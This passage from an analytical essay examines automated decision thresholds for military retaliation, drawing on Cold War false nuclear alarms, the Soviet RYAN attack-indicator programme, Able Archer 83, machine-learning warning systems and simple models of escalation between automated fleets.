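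Anyone who knows the threshold and the base rate can work out the number, even if nobody has written it down. As the last column of the table shows, a designer who lets the fleet fire on the single sensor has in effect decided that a missed attack is at least 101 times as bad as a false launch. An engineer might choose that threshold because it performed well in trials, without realising that they are also making a judgement about war and peace.

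American officials argued for decades about whether to launch nuclear missiles on warning. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, has collected much of the argument. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military aide, opposed the option because the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack, which amounts to saying that the likelihood ratio was too low. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, mainly because of the risk of a false alarm. Harold Brown, who supported a version of it as defence secretary, had argued earlier that it would make a Soviet attack on the missile fields riskier and less attractive. His argument implies that setting the threshold to allow launch on warning would itself lower the base rate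 of attacks, an effect the simple rule leaves out.

Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, tried to avoid the choice. According to a witness, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. Extra missiles reduce *M*, since a country that can absorb an attack and still retaliate loses less by waiting. A state considering an automated trigger could often spend the money on dispersing or protecting its forces instead, and then set a much higher threshold.

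President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning was deliberately unclear about launch on warning. It stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners must remain uncertain about how the United States would respond. A government can leave that question open until a warning arrives, but software needs a definite threshold from the moment someone switches it on, even if the adversary never learns what it is.

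### Four alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado, showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Simulated data for testing the computers had got into the live display. Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo that Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, but within about a minute officers at several command posts noticed that the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes.

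A trigger connected to NORAD's display would have fired, but one connected directly to the satellites and radars would not have. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off as a precaution, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. It also says the popular story that someone loaded the wrong training tape is a distortion. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The centre keeps test data away from the live system whatever caused the failure, but a designer cannot estimate how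 often a fault will occur if nobody can reproduce it.

The next failure was in a chip worth less than half a dollar, in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. NORAD checked the lines by constantly sending a message formatted like a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Early on June 3, 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then 200 eighteen seconds later. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, adds that a display at the Pentagon's command centre later showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

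Hart and Goldwater found that officers dismissed the alarm within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A trigger that read only one display could not have compared the numbers across command posts. Neither could NORAD, because its own screens received their data by another route and it could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

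The June alarm is the only one of the four with a stated trigger in the record. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. The display met that condition, so the crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. On June 6 NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the fault, and the crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape and starting an engine is reversible. In the rule's terms, *F* was small, so a low threshold made sense. If the same condition had controlled a missile launch, it would have started a nuclear war twice in four days. The Air Force later changed the instruction to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors.

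The senators concluded that the machines had failed but the people had corrected them. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, is less reassuring. Within three minutes of the first display, NORAD declared that no sensor had detected anything. Officers still went on to call two conferences, the second at a level that brings in the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One airborne command post took off, and the alert lasted 33 minutes. The reconstruction attributes this to checklists based on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. No one came close to ordering a launch, but the officers gave considerable weight to random numbers on a screen even though the sensors had detected nothing.

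Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate such warnings. Forden and colleagues think the false alarm came from sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The Soviet designers had chosen a low viewing angle to prevent false alarms from sunlight, but with that angle the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up near the autumn equinox so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

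Petrov decided that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. A trigger that counted any satellite report of a launch as an attack would have fired, but not one that required a hundred missiles or radar confirmation. However, radar could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, so waiting for it would use up half the available time. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear who could have ordered a launch that night, so Petrov's judgement may not have been the last safeguard. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle so that sunlight could no longer cause false signals in both views at once.

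A real rocket caused the fourth alarm. On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radars could determine little beyond its height and speed, which resembled those of an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. The burned-out third stage trailed behind it much as a Trident's first stage would. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion on that route could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm at such a track, and the rocket would also have met a preset trigger written in those terms.

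The Russian authorities have never released the details, so their reasons for standing down can only be inferred. Russian satellites showed that no missiles had left the American fields, so the rocket was unlikely to be the start of a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice seems to have got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, the Jamestown Foundation (1999) reported. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but questions that judgment.

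A trigger that required both radar and satellite evidence would not have fired in 1995, partly because the satellites could not observe the waters from which Tridents would come. They would also have shown nothing during a real Trident attack. When a second sensor detects nothing, that is useful evidence only if it could have detected the attack in question.

### How noisy the real system was

The imaginary sensor gave a false alarm once in 27 years. The American system gave them much more often. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences, the meetings that bring in senior commanders, between the start of 1979 and June 1980. The causes were the test data, the chip, a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit, and a Soviet training launch whose path seemed at first to reach North America. GAO lists a fifth conference, on June 6, though the 2023 reconstruction suggests this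 is a mistake.

If a system had treated each of the four as an attack, it would have raised one false alarm about every 137 days. With the same base rate of one attack in a million days, each alarm would have had roughly a one in 7,400 chance of being real. The comparison is a little unfair, since the conferences exist to examine doubtful evidence and none of the four led to the final stage, a conference with the president. But people use their judgement to decide whether to go to that stage, and an automatic trigger would have to replace that judgement with something else.

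GAO thought the test data and chip failures were preventable. It was less hopeful about objects such as the falling rocket, because no system can cover every exception. This makes it hard to estimate a false alarm rate from past faults, since engineers remove the causes they have seen and the next alarm will probably have a different cause.

### What the record leaves out

Nobody launched in any of these cases, but that is poor evidence that nobody would launch in the next one. If a false alarm had led to a large nuclear war, probably no record of it would survive. The surviving records would therefore show no such war whether the chance per alarm was one in a thousand or one in five. This bias is weaker for smaller systems, because a state whose fleet wrongly sank two warships would normally survive to investigate.

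The four alarms also occurred under fairly favourable conditions. Although Petrov's came in a tense year, none happened while the two sides were fighting or while forces were already moving toward war. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation.

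Many incidents are missing from the record. Before June 1980 NORAD did not count the false messages caused by its own computers, though its spokesmen estimated that there were two or three a year. On May 28, 1980, a display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the public did not learn about it until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo decades later. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that some Russians still denied their side had ever had a false alarm.

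The record contains many false alarms and no nuclear attacks, so we cannot tell from it how often the people in these systems would miss a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without reading it would have been right as often as Petrov. Petrov's reasoning was good, but an attacker who knew he would dismiss a launch of five missiles could have opened with five. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater similarly wondered whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. It is therefore hard to compare a machine with human operators, because only one of the humans' two error rates has been observed.

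### Machine learning in early warning

Machine learning could improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks by finding patterns that distinguish attacks from harmless events better than existing rules do. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several projects and proposals. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the known signatures of missiles, or look for odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss.

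Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, say that using AI in American nuclear operations is for now "taking a back seat" to using it in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some progress continues, such as in cybersecurity for nuclear command systems.

The old alarms give a rough idea of what such tools could do. Signature matching might well have helped in 1983, if sunlight on clouds brightens and fades differently from a rocket plume. It would have been less useful in 1979, because the false data came from a simulation designed to look like an attack. Software that checks for faulty sensors would have found nothing wrong in June 1980, because the sensors were fine and the fault was in the messages. The Norwegian rocket had nearly the speed and altitude of a Trident, so a classifier that relied on those features could have made the same mistake as the radar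 computers. A letter from the Norwegian foreign ministry distinguished the rocket from a Trident. Agahi makes the general point that AI may detect a launch reliably but lack the political and military context to determine whether it is a threat.

The base rate also affects how to read a classifier's output. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and ordinary days, and it then gives a 99% probability of attack. That figure would be right if attacks happened on half of all days. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99, so with a base rate of one in a million, the true chance is about one in 10,000. The correction is simple, but someone has to make it before connecting the output to a trigger. Engineers also have no real nuclear attacks to train the classifier on, so the likelihood ratio itself depends on how well the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

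Combining the sensors raises the problem of shared causes again, because an error in a program that reads every sensor and produces a single assessment affects all of them at once. In 1980 officers could detect the fault by comparing NORAD's processed results with data that came directly from some of the sensors. The 2023 reconstruction imagines the officers of June 1980 looking at the output of a sophisticated AI system instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its conclusion. Designers could keep one simple sensor channel outside the combined software and let the system fire only if both indicate an attack, but it would then miss any attack that the simple channel failed to detect.

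## How assumptions about an adversary enter the trigger

The rule for firing depends on two estimates about the adversary: how likely it is to attack, and how much its behaviour before an attack would differ from its behaviour on an ordinary day. No sensor measures either, so the designers supply both when they choose which signs to collect, decide which signs count as hostile, label past cases, weight the signs against each other, and fill in the facts they cannot get. A wrong assumption in any of these steps can make the system fire on a harmless neighbour even when every sensor works correctly.

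The best-documented attempt to write down such assumptions is RYAN, a Soviet programme of the 1980s for detecting preparations for a Western nuclear attack. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". RYAN only informed people who could launch an attack, but it had most of the parts of a trigger, including a list of indicators, a numerical score and a danger level.

### A score built on a premise

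*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), which the government declassified in part in 2015, gives the fullest American account. It reports that KGB analysts assumed the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. A computer model, in use from 1979, was supposed to measure how close the United States was to that point. It held 40,000 weighted items of data, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The model scored Soviet power against a fixed American score of 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60, would have a comfortable margin at 70, and would be dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

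The weights reportedly came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The data included the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. These resources matter much less in a nuclear exchange that is over in an hour than in a war that lasts for years, which the side that can keep building tanks tends to win.

The score also measured relative power, not American intentions. A stagnant Soviet economy could lower it even if American plans stayed the same, and a low score was a warning of attack only if the premise was true. Later events are strong evidence against that premise. Soviet power kept declining until the country collapsed in 1991, very probably falling well below 40 on any such scale. The United States did not attack, but a launch system connected to the score would have started a nuclear war in response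 to economic decline.

The Board found no sign that anyone had tied the model to military plans. Its report contains the statement that the Soviet Union would strike first within a few weeks of falling below 40, but censors blacked out the words just before it, so it is hard to know whose claim this was or how seriously to take it.

Even the programme's main sponsor, Yuri Andropov, seems to have doubted that the Americans would start a war. In 1981, as head of the KGB, he made it the agency's "main objective" not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech that the National Security Archive (2018) published from Ukrainian files. That year he also told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. A government can sensibly watch for an attack it thinks unlikely, but the instructions to KGB officers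 abroad described a growing threat of war and omitted his doubt.

### Cattle, blood banks and crisis management

RYAN also gave intelligence officers a list of things to watch, which the KGB expanded to 292 indicators. They included unusually full car parks at the White House, blood drives, the transfer of gold and other assets abroad, and the evacuation of museums. Some were quite sensible; for example, the watchers had identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, publishes and discusses documents on RYAN from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. Jones thinks the full list looks more rational than the short version known earlier.

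Other indicators were based on how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, would itself have prepared for war. Fischer explains that the Pact would have stockpiled oil and slaughtered cattle, so its intelligence services looked for the same behaviour in the West. But a third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have attacked without these preparations. Mass slaughter of cattle would therefore probably not have preceded a real attack, and a cattle disease might well have caused it in peacetime.

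The KGB also had to decide what counted as hostile. Both the KGB and the Stasi had good agents inside NATO headquarters and knew the alliance's crisis procedures in detail. NATO had designed these procedures to detect a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defence, but the two services simply declared that they could serve an attack as well. The same is true of most defensive preparations. Counting them as hostile is dangerous because a frightened neighbour then cannot take precautions without moving closer to the trigger's threshold.

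A long list creates a further problem when one cause produces many signs. NATO's autumn exercises involved protective suits, new communications procedures and a large airlift of troops, all of which were in the catalogue. Suppose a watch officer counts 20 signs, each twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary day. If the signs were independent, they would multiply the odds of an attack by about a million, raising a one-in-a-million chance to about even. But if a single exercise produced all 20, and exercises are twice as likely before an attack, the signs only double the chance, to two in a million.

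Fischer found no ranking or weights for the indicators in the Stasi files, and no set number of them that would have predicted an attack. This may be consistent with the Board's 40,000 weights, because the computer model seems to have compared the power of the two sides, whereas the catalogue listed signs of immediate preparation for an attack. No known formula combined those signs.

### What the officers sent to Moscow

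The KGB most wanted to learn of an American decision to attack, ideally from an agent close to the people who would make it. It had no such agent, so it watched for indirect signs in places such as car parks. By 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, "though to varying degree". The documents contain no guidance on how to treat the other 66. An analyst who ignores a missing indicator assumes in effect that it would have matched the rest.

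Analysts can also assume the worst when they lack information about an adversary. Warsaw Pact sources credited the American Pershing II missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres, which would have put Moscow within reach. The Board gives its range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases in West Germany. The Soviets built Perimeter partly because they feared losing their leadership within minutes, and that fear was based partly on an overestimate of the missile's range.

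In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Regular reports were a reasonable idea, because nobody can interpret a warning sign without knowing how often it appears on ordinary days. But headquarters praised officers for finding things. The officers working on RYAN in London did not believe that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They still reported the signs on the list. One reported a local campaign for blood donors, which Moscow singled out as especially interesting. In March 1984 the London station cabled Moscow a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise, marked "of strategic importance". KGB reports usually left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that this one came from the press.

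The Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. London also often failed to send its fortnightly reports, so Moscow probably got the alarming items but missed some of the record of quiet weeks.

Pressure of this kind weakens evidence. Suppose an indicator appears in 90% of the fortnights before an attack and in 10% of ordinary ones. If officers report it only when they see it, a report is nine times as likely before an attack. But if officers who find nothing still report it half the time, Moscow will receive a report in 95% of the fortnights before an attack and 55% of ordinary ones, which makes a report less than twice as likely before an attack. A trigger that still treated it as nine times as likely would greatly overestimate the danger.

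Much of what is known about the London station comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was spying for Britain and later defected. The Stasi and KGB files confirm that RYAN existed and what it looked for, but they contain much less information about how frightened anyone was.

### Able Archer

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) retells the scenario, in which a war began in Yemen and spread until Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway had fallen to the Soviet Union. The 1983 exercise used new message procedures and moved the forces, on paper, from normal readiness to general alert. Gordievsky later recalled that on November 8 or 9 Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. There was no such alert, but the telegram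 implied that the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun.

Soviet forces certainly acted unusually. The Board lists more than 36 intelligence flights, a halt to almost all other flying from November 4 to 10, and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reports, from documents released in 2021, that fighter-bombers in East Germany had stood on 24-hour alert loaded with nuclear bombs. At least part of this finding was an inference. According to The War Zone, a defence news site, one squadron had a weight and balance problem after fitting a jamming pod to an aircraft, and American analysts concluded that the aircraft must be carrying weapons the squadron had never loaded before.

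Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, saw signs of the alert at the time and advised against raising American readiness in response. In a later memo, which the National Security Archive published with *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), he wondered what would have happened if American forces had raised their readiness. The Board thought Perroots and his colleagues had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them what a change in Soviet behaviour might mean.

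Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Jones and others think Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) makes the most detailed case against this view, drawing on Warsaw Pact archives. Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that its "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, and several senior officers and officials later denied that there had been any fear of imminent attack. The general staff had also immediately accepted Stanislav Petrov's report in September that the satellite warning was false, which would be odd if they were expecting an attack. *¿Un ataque con misiles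 nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) agrees that RYAN did not begin operating until 1984 and so could not have set off a crisis in 1983, but concedes that nobody has satisfactorily explained some of the Soviet military movements.

Some of the evidence on both sides is uncertain. Miles dates the end of the Soviet alert to November 9, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, and reasonably asks why frightened leaders would relax then. The Board dates it to November 11, when the exercise ended, which would explain the timing. Marshal Akhromeev, who reportedly rejected Perimeter's automatic trigger, said in 1991 that Gordievsky's story was false and that nobody had considered war imminent, but the Board reports that he called war "imminent" in 1984.

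Some Soviet air units probably prepared seriously for nuclear war, but the leadership probably did not come close to ordering one. The case that RYAN did not cause the alert is fairly strong. Officers in London were already collecting information for it, even if Moscow had not settled how to combine their reports, but no known document connects those reports to the alert.

The Warsaw Pact also had better information than the catalogue provided. Miles reports that a Stasi agent at NATO headquarters saw no preparation for war, and that Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. According to an East German military assessment, the nuclear part of the scenario served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world. A trigger that used only the catalogue would have lacked this information,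 which people could use to discount the troop flights and protective suits.

### Learning from past conflicts

Instead of writing a list of indicators, designers could train a model on past conflicts to find the patterns that came before an attack. This avoids some of RYAN's mistakes, because a model trained on good data would give little weight to indicators that don't predict attacks, such as the one about cattle. But people still have to label which past cases were attacks, which were preparations for attack and which were harmless.

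The Soviet alert of November 1983 shows how hard it can be to label training data. An engineer who includes the alert has to choose a label for it, even though historians have argued about the case for more than thirty years. In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders perceived no genuine danger of war and that their talk of one was propaganda. In 1990 the Board reviewed much the same events, with some new evidence, and decided that the fear had probably been real. If the engineer labels the alert "propaganda", the model learns that loading nuclear bombs can be just for show, but if the label is "preparing to strike first", it learns to treat the same activity as an emergency.

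Past records also reflect where a state was looking. Suppose that the country with the underwater fleet has two neighbours, that each sends 1,000 warships past its coast, and that 50 ships from each neighbour test their targeting radar on the way. The country distrusts its northern neighbour, so it watches 90% of the northern ships but only 20% of the southern ones. Its files will contain 45 incidents from the north and 10 from the south. A model trained on the incidents alone will treat northern ships as four and a half times as threatening, although the two navies behave identically. Engineers can correct this easily if the files also show how many ships from each neighbour the country watched, but not if it kept only the incidents.

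Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that a model trained on biased data will repeat the bias or make it worse. The article is a philosophical argument about whether a war can be won, but much of it also applies to whether one is about to start. Renic doubts that wars are similar enough to compare, since what counts as success differs from one conflict to another. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy body counts and badly underestimated the other side's will. A model trained on their files would have had very little data on that will, despite having plenty on enemy deaths.

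Major attacks, including surprise invasions as well as nuclear strikes, are also too rare to train on. The invasions are few and spread over decades in which weapons and tactics changed. A model trained only to minimize errors would learn to predict peace every day and would almost always be right. Engineers can counter this by making missed attacks count for more in training, but deciding how much more means setting the cost ratio again.

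The shortage of cases makes testing as hard as training. If designers hold back ten past attacks for a test, a model that misses a quarter of attacks would still identify all ten about 6% of the time. Designers can add simulated attacks, but officers have to write the simulations, and they will tend to imagine an enemy who prepares for war as they would, as the KGB did when it watched for the mass slaughter of cattle as a sign that the West was preparing to attack.

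### Raven Sentry and Rhombus Power

Two recent systems are often cited as evidence that machine learning can forecast attacks. One is Raven Sentry, which an American special forces intelligence unit developed with Silicon Valley contractors between 2019 and 2021 to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. It compared records of past violence with weather data, social media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images. It reportedly predicted the time, place and death toll of attacks with 70% accuracy.

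The 70% figure means little without the number of false alarms. If attacks occurred in 30% of the places and periods the model assessed, a program that always predicted no attack would also have been 70% accurate. The figure may instead mean that the model caught 70% of attacks. Suppose, then, that it made 1,000 forecasts, that ten of them concerned real attacks, and that it gave a false alarm in a tenth of the rest. It would have issued 106 warnings, of which seven were right. Such warnings might be very useful for deciding where to send a patrol, but opening fire because of them would be disastrous. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings, because an insurgent group that sees reinforcements arrive may call off its attack.

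Unlike a trigger for starting a war, Raven Sentry also had many recent attacks by the same enemy to learn from, because the war in Afghanistan was already under way.

Representatives of Rhombus Power, an American company, say that its models anticipated Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, and about four weeks ahead estimated the starting date "almost to the day". The models had learned from about ten years of data, going back to just before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Their inputs were suspicious financial activity, logistics, weapons flows, construction and the tone of media reports, which are similar to the indicators in RYAN's catalogue.

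If the claim is accurate, the forecast was impressive, but it is a single success, and the company selected it after the event. Judging it would require every warning the models gave over the same years, including those about countries that nobody invaded. The spring of 2021 would be a particularly good test, because Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then withdrew many of them. If a model also predicted war that spring, it was detecting troops rather than a decision to invade.

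### Bias, noise and values

Three different things can be wrong with an objectionable output of such a system, and they need different remedies, though people often call all of them bias. Bias is error in one direction. If the true chance of attack is 2% and five analysts estimate 6%, 7%, 6%, 8% and 7%, they share a bias. If they estimate 0%, 5%, 1%, 3% and 1%, they are right on average, and the scatter is noise. Averaging more estimates reduces noise but not bias, so adding KGB stations that worked from the same catalogue would not have corrected the premise behind it.

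A disagreement about values, such as how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks, may involve no error, and better data would not settle it. Buchanan and Imbrie, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from their book on AI and war, report that some analysts think American planners worry more about false alarms, while Chinese planners, with a smaller arsenal and weaker early warning, worry more about missing an attack. If so, the two could agree on the chance of an attack and still choose different thresholds. A Soviet leader who remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 might also have accepted many false alarms to avoid another.

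The danger is that someone enters a preference as if it were a fact. Suppose the real daily chance of attack is one in a million, but an analyst enters one in 100,000 out of caution. A commander, unaware of this, then makes the threshold ten times lower for the same reason. The system will now fire on evidence 100 times weaker than it would have needed with an accurate estimate and the original threshold, although each person intended only a tenfold margin.

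The Board proposed that analysts set out each plausible explanation of an adversary's behaviour and give it separate weights for its likelihood and for the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still have advised caution because of what might happen if it was real.

### Whether anyone can correct the assumptions

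Defenders of automation can reply that assumptions in a trigger are at least written down, so other people can read, dispute and change them. They can't do that with suspicions about a rival that a president may never voice. This is a real advantage, and RYAN's files partly support it. In 1984 a senior KGB officer told the Stasi that the indicators needed revision and worried about being deceived by them. Fischer could identify the mirror-imaging thirty years later because the indicators, including the one about cattle, were on paper.

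The people who could read RYAN's assumptions mostly could not change them. Mielke repeatedly asked Moscow to consider other ways a war might begin, especially a crisis in central Europe, but Moscow ignored him. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought RYAN was a waste of time but carried out his orders. Americans were best placed to point out that they did not slaughter cattle before a war, but they were not allowed to see the list.

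Experience did not correct the premise either. A year without an attack could mean that the United States was peaceful, that it was not yet strong enough to attack, or that Soviet vigilance had deterred it. According to Schaefer and colleagues, the KGB was still sending out monthly reports in April 1989. One September 1987 report on signs of a sudden nuclear missile attack covered NATO's elimination of some of its own missiles.

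The reply is weakest for learned models, because most of what these models learn is not written down anywhere. Renic warns that such a system may be as unreliable as a human adviser, with errors that are harder to find and correct. Its designers can still test it indirectly by giving the fleet's software the same ship twice, with identical course, speed and radar emissions, and changing only the flag. If the score rises for the northern neighbour's flag, the model has learned the navy's old suspicions. But this test finds only the biases that someone thinks to look for, and designers who share the navy's suspicions may regard the higher score as correct.

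## What happens when automated systems respond to each other

So far, the ships approaching the underwater fleet have had crews. Suppose the northern neighbour builds armed underwater vehicles of its own. Both countries test their vehicles in conditions they consider realistic, but neither expects them to meet another uncrewed fleet. The first country's vehicles then detect some of the neighbour's just outside its territorial sea. They move slowly closer and use active sonar, which emits sound pulses and detects the echoes, to find out what the neighbour's vehicles are carrying.

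The neighbour's vehicles are programmed to jam an adversary's sonar with noise, so they jam the first country's sonar. The first country's vehicles are programmed to treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots near its source. The neighbour's vehicles are programmed to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they sink all of the first country's vehicles with missiles.

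Each rule looks defensible on its own. A navy wants to know what is off its coast. Jamming hurts nobody and protects military secrets. A patrol boat's crew might well fire a warning shot before doing anything worse, and almost any commander would claim the right to shoot back. An admiral reviewing either country's rules would probably have approved them. Neither government wanted a battle and nobody chose to have one, which is one reason lawyers find it hard to assign blame for it.

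Someone who had both sets of rules could have predicted it easily. If each system recognises 20 acts and has one fixed reply to each, there are only 40 rules, and an engineer could trace every possible chain in an afternoon. But states keep such rules secret, because an adversary who knew them could stay just short of a trigger or set one off on purpose.

Either country could also have prevented the sinking alone, because it depended on every step in the sequence. The first country's vehicles could have backed off when jammed, or the neighbour's could have moved away from the warning shots. But if a patrol vehicle retreats whenever it is jammed, anyone with an underwater loudspeaker can drive it away.

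No one has died at this point, because the vehicles have no crews, and the two governments may still be able to settle the matter. But the first country programmed its fleet to fire at the source of any attack on the country. If its remaining vehicles classify the sinking as the start of such an attack, the next missiles may hit crewed ships.

### A small model of escalation

In a simple model of the exchange, the first provocation has size 1, and the size of each side's reply is the size of the other's last act times a fixed number, called that side's gain. If the two gains are *r* and *s*, each exchange (one reply from each side) multiplies the size of the acts by *r* × *s*, so after *n* exchanges the size is (*r* × *s*)ⁿ. The conflict grows if *r* × *s* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1.

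If both gains are 1.2, each side replies with a fifth more force than it received, which many officers would call measured. When each side replies once per exchange, the acts are 8.9 times the size of the original provocation after six exchanges and more than ten times its size after seven. If both gains are 0.9, the acts shrink to less than a quarter of the original size after seven exchanges.

| First country's gain | Neighbour's gain | Product | Size after seven exchanges |
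|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 12.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.7 |

Because only the product matters, a restrained country can keep the peace with an aggressive one, as in the third row. But in the last two rows, the first country's gain stays the same, and a small change in the neighbour's software turns a conflict that fades into one that grows. A state therefore can't establish that its system is stable by examining that system alone.

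Overestimating the other side's acts has the same effect as aggression. Suppose both countries set a gain of 0.9, but each side's sensors overestimate the other's acts by 15%. Each side's effective gain is then 1.035, the product is about 1.07, and the conflict slowly grows even though both sides mean to reply with less than they received.

The model does not include speed. Seven exchanges take a week at one per day, which gives ministers time to telephone each other, but only 70 seconds at one every ten seconds. Automation can make a spiral more dangerous without raising any side's gain, because it removes time that people might have used to lower it.

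Politics may also make automated systems respond more strongly to each other. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine leaders who tighten their automated defence policies during negotiations to look tough. The resulting counterattacks are disproportionate, and each one crosses a further red line. Leaders who want to reverse the process find that this is difficult in practice and makes them look weak at home. The scenario is speculative and ends in a war that kills almost everyone, but its first step is quite plausible because a leader can change a setting more easily than move an army.

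### Richardson's equations

The model is a simplified relative of one that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, developed between the world wars to describe arms races. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two rivals, Richardson's equations for how fast they change are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the expense holds each side back. The numbers *g* and *h* represent the grievances that would make each side arm even against a disarmed rival. If *y* stayed fixed, *x* would settle at (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so the first side's gain is *k*/*a*. Likewise, the second side's gain is *l*/*b*. As in the simpler model, the arms race levels off if the product of these gains is less than 1.

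Unlike the simpler model, the model with grievances can settle at a high level of arms. Suppose both gains are 0.9 and each side would keep one unit of arms even if the other had none. Each then settles at ten units, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. A stable pair of automated systems could likewise settle into a constant exchange of jamming and warning shots, far more than either state would have started alone, with many chances for an accident.

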